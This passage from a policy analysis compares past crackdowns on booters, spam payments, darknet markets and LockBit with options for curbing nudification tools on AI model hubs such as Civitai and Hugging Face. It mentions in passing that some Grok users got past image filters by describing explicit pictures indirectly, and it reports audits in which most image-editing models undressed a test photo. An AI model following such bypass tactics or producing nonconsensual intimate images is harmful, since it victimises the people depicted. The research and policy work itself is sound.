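The April 2026 round relied much more on warnings. The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026) reports that police from 21 countries took down 53 domains, arrested four people and sent more than 75,000 warning emails and letters to suspected users. Paganini's *Operation PowerOFF* (2026) reports that they also obtained data on more than three million accounts. Police therefore sent about one warning for every 40 accounts, although one person can have several accounts and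 many people who register never buy an attack.

These warnings went to people who had already signed up, unlike the British adverts, which reached people who were still searching. Police could have tested whether warnings also work on existing customers by sending the letters in random order and comparing how many attacks recipients and those still waiting ordered, but none of the announcements mentions such a test.

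American authorities seized eight of the domains, including two whose operators claimed to launch tens of thousands of attacks a day, and joined the Dutch police in a new search advert campaign. *U.S. authorities conduct cyber operations as part of global crackdown*, the announcement by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Alaska, refers to the "success" of earlier cases but does not report what happened to the number of attacks. No published study appears to measure the effect of any round since 2024.

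In September 2026 the United States seized NightmareStresser, which had more than 550,000 users and charged from €25 to €19,999. Greig reports that customers had used it for hundreds of attacks since 2022, but Markovic (2026), in *FBI takes down one of the longest-running DDoS-for-hire services*, says hundreds of thousands, which is more plausible for a site with that many users. Police had already seized one of NightmareStresser's domains in 2022, but the service stayed in business for almost four more years and advertised itself as the "longest-running" platform of its kind.

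## What did cutting off payments and undermining trust do to crimeware markets?

A booter can replace a lost web address for a few dollars, but will struggle much more to replace a bank that accepts its customers' card payments, or a reputation good enough that strangers will pay in advance. The best evidence on payments comes from the trade in medicines, replica watches and pirated software sold through spam. These goods are not crimeware, but their sales paid for a lot of it, since spammers rented botnets to send their messages.

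### Many websites, few banks

When a customer pays a website by card, the customer's bank sends the money over a network such as Visa to the seller's bank. The seller needs a merchant account with that bank to receive the money. If customers dispute their payments and the seller has disappeared, the seller's bank has to refund them, so many banks turn away sellers they consider risky.

*Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) found that three banks handled payments for over 95% of spam-advertised goods. The researchers collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam between August and October 2010 and placed more than 100 orders with the sites behind them. They obtained payment details for 76 orders, and those payments had gone to just 13 banks. The 95% figure is weighted by how much spam advertised each seller, so the three banks' share of actual sales may have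 been different.

A concentrated service is a chokepoint only if its customers can't easily replace it. One Russian company had registered almost 40% of the domains, but its customers could move to any of about 900 other registrars. They could choose from thousands of hosting companies and millions of hacked computers. A new merchant account, by contrast, took days or weeks to arrange, and few banks knowingly accepted such sellers. In the four months after the study, many sellers changed banks, but the researchers saw only one bank that was not already on their list.

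Losing an account is also expensive. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, explain that banks commonly hold back 10% of a risky seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds. If the bank closes the account, the seller may never get this money. The loss is roughly

loss = money held back + (daily sales × days without card payments) + fees for a new account

A business with sales of $10,000 a day could have $180,000 held back. If it needs ten days to find another bank, it also loses $100,000 in sales. By contrast, a new domain costs less than $1 and takes minutes to set up.

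Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American banks refuse to send card payments to the few banks they had identified. They argued that banks could update such a list faster than sellers could open new accounts. The response that followed was narrower, with Visa tightening its rules in June 2011 and the owners of well-known brands beginning to complain about individual sellers.

### Complaints to the card networks

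A brand owner complained by ordering its own product from a suspicious website and reporting the purchase to the card network, which traced the payment to a bank. The bank then had to act against the seller or risk a fine.

McCoy and colleagues studied 40 affiliate programmes, the businesses that ran the online shops and paid spammers a commission; 25 sold medicines and 15 sold pirated software. The researchers tried to place 676 orders over two years, and 429 of the payments went through. They also knew the dates of about 170 complaints, and in all but a handful of cases the account stopped taking payments within 30 days.

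The table is based on their counts of what happened to later orders after an account stopped being used, with or without a complaint.

| Later orders | Medicines, no complaint (141 accounts) | Medicines, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Went through at the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through at another bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
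| Did not go through | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints forced most sellers of medicines to change banks, but almost all of them found another. Software sellers had more trouble, although the 38% figure represents only six accounts. An order could also fail because the seller had recognised the buyer as an investigator, so a failed order doesn't always mean the seller had no bank.

Messages among the software sellers suggest a bigger effect. In late November 2011, one programme told its spammers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A member of a Russian-language forum wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era", using the trade's name for pirated software. A week later the same person reported that all the programmes had closed. This was an exaggeration, since the researchers could still buy from some in 2012. A Latvian bank that several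 programmes had used also failed in an unrelated scandal at about the same time, so the complaints were not the only cause.

The difference between the two trades is probably due to how persistent the complaints were. One large software company complained about every seller it could find and then about each new account, so any bank that took on these sellers could expect trouble almost immediately. Complaints about medicines were less thorough, and the medicine trade was larger and more profitable.

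Sellers of medicines stayed in business, but the steps they took to do so made sales harder to complete and put their accounts at risk. To keep investigators out, some began asking new customers for a copy of a driving licence or a prescription. A spammer at one programme that did this reported that only about 10% of orders were being completed. Sellers also disguised their payments. Before the new rules, nearly 90% of payments for medicines carried the correct category code, but by mid-2012 close to 70% carried a false one, such as the code for cosmetics or groceries. One software seller took payments through a Spanish car rental company. These disguises are risky because a bank can close an account for using a false code without waiting for a brand owner to complain.

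Two software programmes solved the problem more easily by dropping the complaining company's products while they kept selling everyone else's. Only a brand's owner could complain that a seller was infringing it, so the company had no further grounds for complaint and the banks kept the accounts open.

The software trade remained badly disrupted for at least eight months, until the study's data end. Some sellers tried PayPal and Bitcoin instead of cards, reportedly without success. The researchers measured only whether sellers could take payments, not whether anyone received less spam, fewer people bought fake medicine, or botnet operators lost income.

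### PayPal stops paying booters

Booters earned too little to get their own merchant accounts. An account for a high-risk business cost roughly $25,000–50,000 to set up, while Asylum Stresser, an established booter, made about $2,079 a month. Asylum's leaked database showed that it received 99.4% of its revenue through PayPal (Karami, Park and McCoy, 2015, *Stress Testing the Booters*). PayPal was therefore the chokepoint for most booters.

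The researchers monitored booters' payment pages from 22 April to 7 June 2014, then began reporting the PayPal accounts they found. PayPal investigated, froze accounts and the money in them, and looked for other accounts. The study describing this action appeared in 2015, so the 2017 date given by Vu and colleagues must be wrong.

The results cover 23 booters that could take PayPal payments at least half the time before the action. PayPal was unavailable at about 20% of them beforehand and 63% during the action. The average PayPal account lasted 7.8 days before the action and 3.1 days afterwards. Seven of the 23 booters closed, and most of the others added Bitcoin or another payment method.

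Booters often fail, so some of the seven might have closed anyway, and the researchers had no comparison group to rule this out. But they included only booters that used PayPal at least once after the action began, so the sample leaves out any that gave up immediately. Several operators said they closed because they had lost money in frozen accounts.

Karami and colleagues give two reasons to think booters' revenue fell after the action, though they did not measure it. Operators kept opening new PayPal accounts even though they risked losing the money in them, which would make little sense if customers were equally happy to pay in Bitcoin. And at Lizard Stresser, which accepted only Bitcoin, just 176 of 12,935 registered users (1.4%) bought a subscription, compared with 15% at Asylum and 23% at VDO (the researchers' code name for a third booter), both of which took PayPal. Lizard Stresser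 had been in the news, however, so many people may have registered out of curiosity. Its support requests are better evidence, because 42 of the 225 came from people who wanted to pay with PayPal.

The action did not shut booters out of PayPal permanently. About half a year later, between December 2014 and February 2015, VDO was still taking PayPal at least some of the time and earned an estimated $24,700 a month. Some booters sent customers through an intermediate website so PayPal could not see where they came from. Others gave payment details only to customers who contacted support, which hid the details from automated monitoring but also put off customers who wanted instant access.

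Booters eventually moved to cryptocurrency, as Vu and colleagues report. The researchers observed the disruption for at least five weeks but did not measure the number of attacks, so we don't know whether victims benefited. Collier and colleagues later found that attacks still grew steadily, though they might have grown even faster if customers had still been able to pay with a few clicks.

### The police run a market

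Anonymous markets already used cryptocurrency, so police could not ask a payment company to cut them off. But their buyers rely on reviews, and their sellers rely on administrators to keep the site safe. Operation Bayonet attacked this trust in the summer of 2017.

Dutch police secretly took over Hansa, one of the markets, and ran it for 27 days. In early July, while they were running it, the FBI closed AlphaBay, the largest market, without announcing that it was responsible. Many AlphaBay users moved to Hansa, where the police had switched off the encryption of private messages and could read customers' addresses. On 20 July the police closed Hansa and revealed what they had done.

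van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018), in *Lost in the Dream*, studied what happened at Dream Market, which then became the largest market. New registrations on its forum rose from about 20 a day to more than 60. The researchers identified 220 sellers who joined in July and August, and looked up their names and encryption keys in a search engine that covered several markets. A seller's key works like a signature, so it can link a new account to an old one even if the name is different.

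Half of the 220 sellers came from AlphaBay, 2% from Hansa and 8% from both. The other 40% had no traceable history. (The paper's text gives 40% for AlphaBay, but its chart and its count of 131 migrants imply 50%, and an earlier fact sheet from the Dutch research organisation TNO also gives 50%.) Two-thirds of the 131 migrants kept both their name and their key. The rest changed one or both, which made them harder for the police to follow and for old customers to find.

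Sellers from AlphaBay arrived soon after it closed and carried on as before, as sellers had done after earlier closures. After the police revealed that they had been running Hansa, few more migrants arrived, but sellers without a history kept joining. Van Wegberg and Verburgh suspect that many of these were old sellers who gave up their reviews and regular customers because they feared the police had identified them. A handful are known to have tried to start again because they gave themselves away, for example by registering a new key with an old email address.

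This explanation is plausible but unproven. A seller who successfully changes identity looks exactly like a newcomer. Some of the new sellers may really have been new, because the operation was in the news around the world and earlier research had linked publicity about market closures to higher sales. The small number of migrants from Hansa is also weak evidence, because Hansa was much smaller than AlphaBay.

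The study ended within weeks and did not measure sales, so the operation's lasting effect is unknown. Dream Market replaced the closed markets almost immediately. *The Network of Online Stolen Data Markets* gives another reason to doubt that police operations change much in the long run. It found that sellers of stolen data moved between markets along largely the same routes before and after a police operation. Neither study measured harm to victims, and it is not obvious how to measure that harm for drug sales.

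### LockBit after February 2024

LockBit rented ransomware to affiliates, who broke into companies and normally kept 80% of each ransom. Its operators needed both affiliates and victims to trust them. Affiliates had to believe that the service was safe to use and would supply the program that unlocked a victim's files. Victims had to believe that paying would get their files back and keep their data from being published.

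In February 2024, police from several countries acted against the LockBit group in Operation Cronos. They seized 34 servers and about 1,000 decryption keys, and arrested two affiliates. They also took over the site where LockBit published stolen data and used it to publish information about the group. According to Trend Micro, a security company, the operation revealed that LockBit had kept the data of victims who had paid to have it deleted. In May the authorities named the group's alleged administrator and imposed sanctions.

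LockBit's leak site was back online five days after the February 2024 operation. Pa Pa, Sekine and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Analysis of LockBit 3.0's Extortion Lifecycle*, checked the site every six hours from June 2023 to December 2024 and recorded 1,856 victims. New listings surged in May 2024, but many were old victims listed again, perhaps to make the group look busy. Listings of new victims levelled off after arrests in August and fell sharply after more arrests in October, so the decline can't all be due to the February operation.

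Victims also seemed to become less afraid. Before the operation, LockBit often removed a victim from the site more than ten days before the deadline, which suggests an early payment. Afterwards, nearly all early removals came in the last five days before the deadline. Pa Pa and colleagues conclude that victims were waiting to see whether LockBit would carry out its threats. A removal doesn't prove payment, though, since LockBit may have had other reasons to delete an entry.

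Better evidence comes from a leak of LockBit's own records in May 2025. In *From Lamborghinis to Ladas*, Gray, Manatova and colleagues (2025) analysed the leaked database, which covered just over four months of a new version, LockBit 4.0, and checked its payments against Bitcoin's public records. Affiliates had prepared attacks on 156 companies, of which 18 (11.5%) had paid. The rate for the previous version was 54%, according to British police, who may have counted victims differently. Even among the 118 victims that the researchers could confirm, only 15% paid.

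The 18 victims paid about $2.5 million in total, including a single ransom of about $2 million. LockBit had once claimed to be selective about affiliates, but now it invited anyone to join for $777. Only ten of the 75 accounts in the database had received a ransom. Arete, which helps ransomware victims, saw no cases involving LockBit 4.0 in 2025.

It is hard to say how much of this collapse was due to lost trust. The police had also taken LockBit's servers and arrested affiliates, and sanctions can make it illegal for victims to pay. The share of victims who pay may have fallen at other ransomware groups too, and Gray and colleagues have no comparison group.

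LockBit partly recovered from the damage in about two years. It released version 5.0 in 2025, and Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* ranked it fourth among ransomware groups, with 163 of the 2,122 victims listed that quarter. That is about 8%, compared with more than 20% of reported incidents in mid-2023.

Other groups more than filled the gap. Together, all groups listed more than twice as many victims in the first quarter of 2026 as in the same quarter of 2024. The largest group, Qilin, listed 338 of the 2026 victims, and a group called The Gentlemen went from 40 to 166 in a single quarter. These counts are an imperfect measure of harm because groups mostly list victims who have refused to pay, so the total can rise when fewer people pay. Criminals can also invent victims. Still, there is no sign that the operation reduced ransomware overall for long.

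The operation had mixed results for individual victims. Those who got free decryption keys clearly benefited. Before the operation, LockBit was offering to sell or delete the data of 83 victims, for an average of about $905,000 each. Afterward, 77 of them did not reappear on the site. The other six reappeared without a price, so LockBit had probably published their data for anyone to download.

### Where these measures worked

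Cutting off payments requires that sellers depend on only a few companies that can refuse to serve them. Booters lost most of their ability to take ordinary payments because they relied on one company for it, and software sellers struggled because few banks would accept them. These companies also need a reason to act. Banks faced fines, and a brand owner was willing to keep making test purchases, which cost only tens of dollars each. When brand owners complained only occasionally, sellers had time to find another bank.

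Payment pressure also works better on businesses that need many small payments. Renewals brought in about 45% of Asylum Stresser's revenue, so its customers would have had to deal with any new payment method repeatedly. A teenager who wants to spend $10 to knock a rival off a game may give up if they have to learn to use Bitcoin, but a company facing a ransom demand has to pay only once and can hire somebody to arrange it. Cutting off card payments would therefore do little against ransomware, and it does less against booters now that more of their customers know how to use cryptocurrency.

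Undermining trust in a criminal service does more damage when its reputation would take longer to rebuild. According to Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q3 2025*, large ransomware services keep their advantage through stability, reputation and an organised network of affiliates. LockBit had spent years building these, so it had a lot to lose. A seller with few reviews can easily start again under a new name.

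But damaging one service's reputation mostly helps its competitors. Affiliates who no longer trusted LockBit could join another service, just as AlphaBay's sellers could move to Dream Market. To shrink a whole market, police have to make people distrust every seller in it, including those the police have never acted against. Police tried to do this by secretly taking over Hansa, and British police later tried it by setting up fake booters. Nobody has shown that such distrust lasts longer than a few months.

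## Would those interventions work on model hubs?

Customers can't use a booter while police keep it offline, but a downloaded model keeps working after the hub deletes its page, and anyone with a copy can share it again. Hubs also handle commissions and run models for their users, though, and they can stop doing either immediately.

The table compares booters with the three things that hubs offer.

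| | Booters | Model files | Paid commissions | Hosted inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the customer copy the product? | No | Yes | Yes, after delivery | No, only the pictures or text it produces |
| Does the customer pay repeatedly? | Usually every month | No, most files are free | Once per order | Often, through subscriptions or credits, though some services are free |
| How many suppliers are there? | Many websites, but a few suppliers carry out most of the attacks | Thousands of uploaders on a few large hubs | Many makers, but few sites that handle orders | Many apps, which depend on fewer computing and payment firms |
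| How much of the use is lawful? | Very little | Most of the visible use | Probably most | Most for general services, very little for nudification apps |

Hosted inference is the service most like a booter. Paid commissions depend heavily on Civitai. According to Ghosh and colleagues, comparable sites such as PixAI and Tensor.Art had no equivalent of its bounties. Civitai could therefore shut down most of the open trade by itself, although buyers and makers who already know each other could continue in private.

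### Civitai bans real people

The closest thing to a real test came in May 2025. Civitai had already banned several kinds of fetish content under pressure from payment companies. It had also stopped letting creators make money from real people's likenesses and made that content harder to find, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported.

Civitai lost card payments despite these concessions. On 20 May, it announced in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that its card processor would leave in three days, then reported in an update that the processor had left a day early without warning. Users could no longer buy Buzz or start memberships by card. Civitai promised cryptocurrency and bank transfers within a week and a new card processor the following month.

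On 22 May, Civitai announced that it was removing all models and images of real people. The ban, set out in *Policy Update* (2025), covers both celebrities and private individuals, and even images suitable for children. Civitai said it had to finish the removal that week to continue talks with specialist payment companies. Its old payment processor had already gone, so the ban was an attempt to win a new one. Civitai also cited new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

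Uploaders could still retrieve their files for a short time, and users organised an archive on Discord. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* later found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face. That is roughly 15% of the number of "Celebrity" models Hawkins and colleagues counted on Civitai at the end of 2024. The archivists may have favoured popular models, in which case the saved models accounted for more than 15% of use.

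Other users moved their models to Tensor.Art. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that in July that site also "temporarily" restricted pornographic models and models of celebrities, giving the same reason. Payment companies had changed the rules of two hubs within two months. But these changes didn't affect the millions of copies people had already downloaded.

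These reports count models, so they can't show whether people made fewer images. The large studies of Civitai can't either, because their data end by January 2025. The 4chan board that Cui and colleagues studied in early 2026 shows that people kept making images, but they had no count from before the ban for comparison.

There is weak evidence that the supply of new adapters fell. Hawkins and colleagues recorded almost 2,400 new models of real people in December 2024 alone, while Butler found 156 such adapters on 4chan in the six months after the ban. But people could also have shared them elsewhere.

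The ban's effect could grow over time, unlike that of a booter seizure, which fades. An adapter works only with a particular model or its close relatives, so when a better image model comes out, somebody has to train a new adapter for every face. Hobbyists have less reason to do that without a large public site and its leaderboard. However, newer models can edit a single photograph without an adapter, and if users switch to those, the ban will have restricted a method that was already in decline.

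### Removing files from Hugging Face

Hugging Face forbids sexual content created "without explicit consent" and any sexual content involving minors. Lin and colleagues say the company does not look for uncensored language models and acts only when users report them. It seems to treat adapters of real people in much the same way. In 2025 it removed some, but not all, of the models journalists had sent it, and asked people to report others, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

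About a year later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found one user offering more than a dozen adapters for making nude images of political figures, including members of Congress. The file names showed that the adapters were for BigLust, a model used mainly for pornography, so a search for that name would have found them. Most of the uploaders from the earlier investigation still had accounts, although some or all of their files were gone.

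The company has been just as inconsistent about hacking models. Stokel-Walker reports that the company removed a version of GLM-5.3 marketed for offensive hacking, but the same developer's other modified GLM-5.3 stayed up. Users only had to accept some conditions to download it.

Relying on reports works poorly for adapters because the person with the best reason to complain usually doesn't know the file exists. Searching file names would find the obvious cases with little effort. Uploaders would then disguise the names, as some already did on Civitai, but a disguised file is also harder for strangers to find.

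Australia has given Hugging Face a stronger reason to act. Its online safety regulator, eSafety, reported that Australians had used models from the hub to make sexual images of children, including real children. After eSafety raised concerns, Hugging Face changed its terms to require account holders to reduce the risk that people will misuse their models this way. Enforcement still depends on someone noticing a breach, but once Hugging Face learns of one, it must enforce the new terms, and eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million if it doesn't.

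A few large hubs host most of the files, and each can delete any file from its own site, so removal meets one condition for success. It doesn't meet the other, control over existing copies, so deleting a file can keep it from newcomers but not from people who already have it. Removal may still be worthwhile, because booters that returned after a seizure lost most of their visitors even though their sites worked as before.

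### Models that the hub runs itself

Hugging Face also has about 1.5 million "Spaces", web pages where anyone can try a model for free without installing anything. In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) investigated Spaces for AI Forensics, an organisation that audits online platforms.

They collected the most popular Spaces in 14 categories and had an AI model read the code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% checked the finished picture for explicit content, and none checked the user's request or photograph. Reading the code would miss any safeguards built into a model or run by an outside service. So they also tested the nine models behind the highest-ranked image-editing Spaces, giving each an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and asking for a topless version. Seven produced one.

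Finally, the researchers set up their own image-editing Spaces, which saved each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they received 1,081 different requests. About 73% were sexual, and 83% of these sexual requests were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the photograph. Women were the subjects of 95% of that group. Of all the sexual requests, 6.7% (about 53) targeted a minor.

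Bouchaud and Semenzin regard 73% as a lower bound for such Spaces, because they did not advertise theirs as sexual. But it could be too high. Every user got an error, so some probably reworded their request and tried again, and each new wording would count as another request. People who want to undress somebody also have fewer other apps to choose from than people who want to remove a background. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how people use Hugging Face in general, but it does show strong demand for this use of free image editors.

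Only 3.6% of the requests involved a recognisable person. The rest seemed to show ordinary people, though some of the photographs may have been AI-generated. Adapters mostly depict famous women, so removing every adapter of a real person would do little for most of the people in these photographs. To protect them, a hub would also have to deal with its Spaces.

Unlike files, Spaces meet nearly all the conditions that made booters vulnerable. They run on computers that one company controls, their users don't receive a copy of the model, and many probably couldn't set one up at home. A decision to act has been missing. Hugging Face admitted to a "gap" in safeguards and said it was working on it, but reportedly also said that filtering requests or scanning pictures across the whole platform was not technically possible. In a letter published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026),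 Senator Margaret Hassan asked the company to explain that claim. Loupia (2026) reports in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that France's commissioner for children referred the findings to the European Commission, the police and the media regulator.

A week after its investigation, AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can undress someone in an image. This weakens Hugging Face's argument but doesn't fully answer it, because if seven of the nine leading image editors can do so, deleting every Space that fails the test would remove most of the useful ones too. Hugging Face could instead require a check on finished pictures, which a few Spaces already have. Users could still copy a Space's code and run it elsewhere without the check, but they would need a suitable computer and some skill.

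Hugging Face also hosts posts that compare undressing services by price and by how well they preserve the victim's face. Bouchaud and Semenzin describe these posts as "a shopping guide". Removing the posts would resemble the closure of Hack Forums' booter section, which preceded the longest fall in attacks that Collier and colleagues found. It would also be easier to justify than removing general image editors, because the posts have hardly any purpose other than helping people choose an undressing service.

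### Pressure from payment firms and other suppliers

Payment pressure works when a seller depends on a few companies that are willing to refuse its business. Civitai was in that position, and it changed its rules within days of losing card payments. But the adapters then moved to Hugging Face, which offers them for free, so there is no payment to block. Payment companies could threaten Hugging Face's other income, but its revenue had passed $100 million a year by June 2026, so it has more bargaining power than Civitai had.

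Nudification apps are a more promising target for payment restrictions. Many sell subscriptions or credits, so they need regular small payments from people who may not want to learn how to use cryptocurrency. PayPal's action against booters suggests that some apps would close and others would find a way round the restrictions.

Hosted services also depend on other suppliers. An earlier dispute involved OctoML, a company that generated images for Civitai's users on rented Amazon computers. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* reported that OctoML executives said some of the images "could be categorized as child pornography". OctoML later dropped Civitai as a customer, and the hub looked for another provider. Losing one computing company did not end the service, and Civitai still runs models for its users today.

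A model's developer can also change its licence. In July 2025, Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, banned the use of its models for sexually explicit content. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) announced that the site would stop running the company's core models and delete explicit images made with them or their descendants. This affected fewer than 6,000 of the site's tens of millions of images. People with their own copies of Stable Diffusion could keep using them regardless of the new licence.

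### Search results and warnings

Britain's National Crime Agency sent Google at least 25 requests to remove booters from its search results between April and August 2024. Vu and colleagues report that booters have since almost disappeared from search engines. They did not measure how the removal affected the number of attacks, but removal should mainly affect newcomers, who don't yet know where to buy an attack.

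A nudification app's website has hardly any lawful use, so a search engine can hide it with little harm to anyone else. Hugging Face has many lawful uses, so Google would have to remove individual pages rather than the whole site, and the uploader could publish the same file on a new page in minutes. Hugging Face's own search is more important, since anyone who searches there for Spaces tagged "not safe for work" can find undressing tools. Hiding those results would leave the tools online but make them harder for casual users to find.

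Many people also find the apps without searching for them. OECD's *YouTube and X Drive Millions to AI Nudify Apps, Enabling Deepfake Abuse* (2026) summarises a report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation. The report found that YouTube and X sent more than 5.7 million users to such apps between December 2025 and March 2026. Removing the apps from search results would not stop this traffic.

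Warnings could work like the British adverts against booters, which seem to have discouraged people who had not yet bought anything. A Space could show the warning just after a user asks it to undress someone. Hugging Face could easily test this by warning half of these users and counting how many in each half try again. Civitai's notices on bounties are not much of a precedent, because many of the explicit requests for real people lacked them.

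To work, a warning also has to tell people clearly that what they are doing is illegal. Using a booter is illegal in most countries, but many customers did not know that. Making a sexual image of an adult without consent is a crime in Britain and some American states, but in many places only sharing it is. In those places, someone who plans to keep the image private could read an accurate warning and conclude that they are safe.

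### Action against apps and hosted services

Australia has the most experience acting against nudification services. In September 2025, eSafety warned a British company whose three services had about 100,000 visits a month from Australians. The company withdrew from Australia, but the services later returned under a new owner, with age checks.

eSafety (2026) reported that traffic to another popular service, owned by an Argentine company, rose sharply over six months to nearly 40,000 Australian visits a month by March 2026. The British company left during roughly the same period, so some of its customers may have moved to the Argentine service, although eSafety does not say so. In May, eSafety ordered the Argentine company to introduce age checks within 14 days.

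That service and two associated ones then shut out Australian users. According to eSafety's *Another three 'nudifying' services go dark in Australia*, the country's seven most popular services have now either withdrawn or taken steps to comply. Together, those seven used to get hundreds of thousands of visits a month.

eSafety's enforcement has succeeded in getting operators to respond, even from abroad, but it is less clear how much it protects victims. Most of the orders concern children's access, so a service can return once it checks ages, and an adult can then use it to make fake nude images of a colleague. eSafety did not publish the number of images or victims before and after the enforcement, or say how many customers moved to less popular services. The Australian government has announced that it will ban nudification services altogether.

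Grok is a useful comparison because it is a hosted service with one owner. Researchers told Wired that filters added since January 2026 appear to have reduced how often Grok undresses real people in images, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Such images also became noticeably rarer on X. Some users still got explicit pictures by describing them indirectly, but others went to Reddit and deepfake forums to complain about the filters. The complaints suggest that at least some of those users had no equally good substitute.

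Large hosted services therefore meet the main condition, because their owners can greatly reduce this use if they want to. Small apps are harder to suppress for long, because their operators can build a replacement from a free model, rented computers and a new web address, and may be out of the regulator's reach.

### What the law covers

The US Take It Down Act, which the president signed three days before Civitai announced its ban, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, websites that host users' content have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted. Such a request can get a nude sample picture removed from a model's page. But the adapter that made the picture isn't an image, so the Act does not clearly cover it. Transformer reported in June 2026 that neither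 the United States nor Britain had explicitly banned distributing such tools, though Britain had passed a law that was not yet in force.

A broader European Union ban took effect on 2 December 2026. The new text, which Jarovsky (2026) quotes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, forbids selling, supplying or using an AI system that generates realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A separate clause covers child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Nvidia, which has agreed to buy Hugging Face, 7% would be many times more than €35 million.

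Under the political agreement reached in May, the ban covers apps built to make such images and also systems put on the European market without reasonable measures to prevent them, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). A general image editor with no checks could therefore break the law, and in June nearly all the Spaces in the AI Forensics audit fit that description.

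How the ban applies to files is less certain. The AI Act treats a model as a component that becomes an AI system when somebody adds other parts, such as a user interface. A working Space is clearly a system, but an adapter that needs another model and a separate program may not be. It is also unclear whether the hub or the uploader would be responsible for supplying it. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). The ban had applied for only three days by 5 December, so it is too early to know its effect.

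In the United States, bans on the tools themselves face constitutional challenges. Elon Musk sued over a Minnesota law against nudification tools, and in September 2026 a judge ruled against him. On the blog Techdirt, Mike Masnick (2026) criticises the ruling for holding that the harm to Musk's free-speech rights was less urgent because he waited almost three months to sue. That reasoning does not settle whether the law is constitutional. Masnick also objects that the law counts the inner thigh as an intimate part and applies even when the person depicted has consented. A law limited to images made without consent would be easier to defend.

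Prosecuting individuals is unlikely to change much by itself. Arrests of booter operators rarely reduced attacks unless police also took their services offline. Those operators were clearly breaking the law, whereas someone who trains an adapter of an actress often isn't. Prosecutors could still deter some of the people who share the finished images, since most of them are not professional criminals. Where the law allows it, prosecutors could also focus on the most prolific adapter makers, such as the user who uploaded 975 adapters of real people.

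### The case against stricter rules

Broad bans remove a lot of lawful work. Civitai's ban covers innocent portraits and parodies as well as adapters for pornography, and Tensor.Art restricted pornographic models, including those that depicted no real person. Artists and adults who make legal erotic pictures of invented characters lost access to tools because other people had misused similar ones.

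Payment companies make this worse because they don't answer to the people affected and have little to gain from careful distinctions. The same pressure has affected sites unrelated to model sharing. 404 Media's *Massive Creator Platform Fansly Bans Furries* reports that Fansly, where many performers earn a living from adult content, banned pictures of human-like animal characters. Fansly blamed payment companies, which it said treat some of these pictures as simulated bestiality. A court would have to give reasons for such a decision and allow an appeal.

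Hubs can also remove models for political reasons. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* describes how Hugging Face took down models that imitated the Chinese president's voice but left up similar ones of the American president. A hub that checks every upload for sexual deepfakes could use the same system to look for satire if a government demanded it.

Researchers also worry that restrictions could hinder their work. Casper and colleagues point out that open models allow more independent testing, and that the release of DeepSeek R1 let outsiders do safety research on a model close to the best of its time. Restrictions can also make misuse harder to study. AI Forensics could audit Spaces because they were public, and auditing a private Discord server would have been much harder. Members of LibreAGI already exchange models directly, so there is no central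 host for a researcher or regulator to ask about the models.

Supporters of stricter hosting reply that they want something much narrower than a ban on sexual content. Bouchaud and Semenzin say they are concerned about images of real, identifiable people who did not consent, and do not object to pornography as such. A rule limited to those images would not cover invented characters, and it would give hubs a clearer standard than payment companies' changing demands.

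They also argue that making a tool harder to get is useful even if determined people still find it. eSafety compares hubs to app stores, which have to check what they distribute even though nobody expects them to prevent all misuse. Julie Inman Grant, who heads eSafety, wants to keep "adding friction". The evidence from booters supports this argument for casual users, and Spaces attract people who want a result in the browser without installing anything. To move to Discord, they would have to find an invitation and learn to run a model, and many probably wouldn't bother.

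This reply is convincing for Spaces that undress people in photographs and for adapters that combine a named person with a pornographic model. In both cases the victim is identifiable, there is little lawful use, and the hub can act without banning a whole class of models. The reply is much less convincing for uncensored language models, because security testers and researchers also use them, downloading one doesn't victimize any particular person, and anyone who loses access to one can easily make another from an ordinary model.
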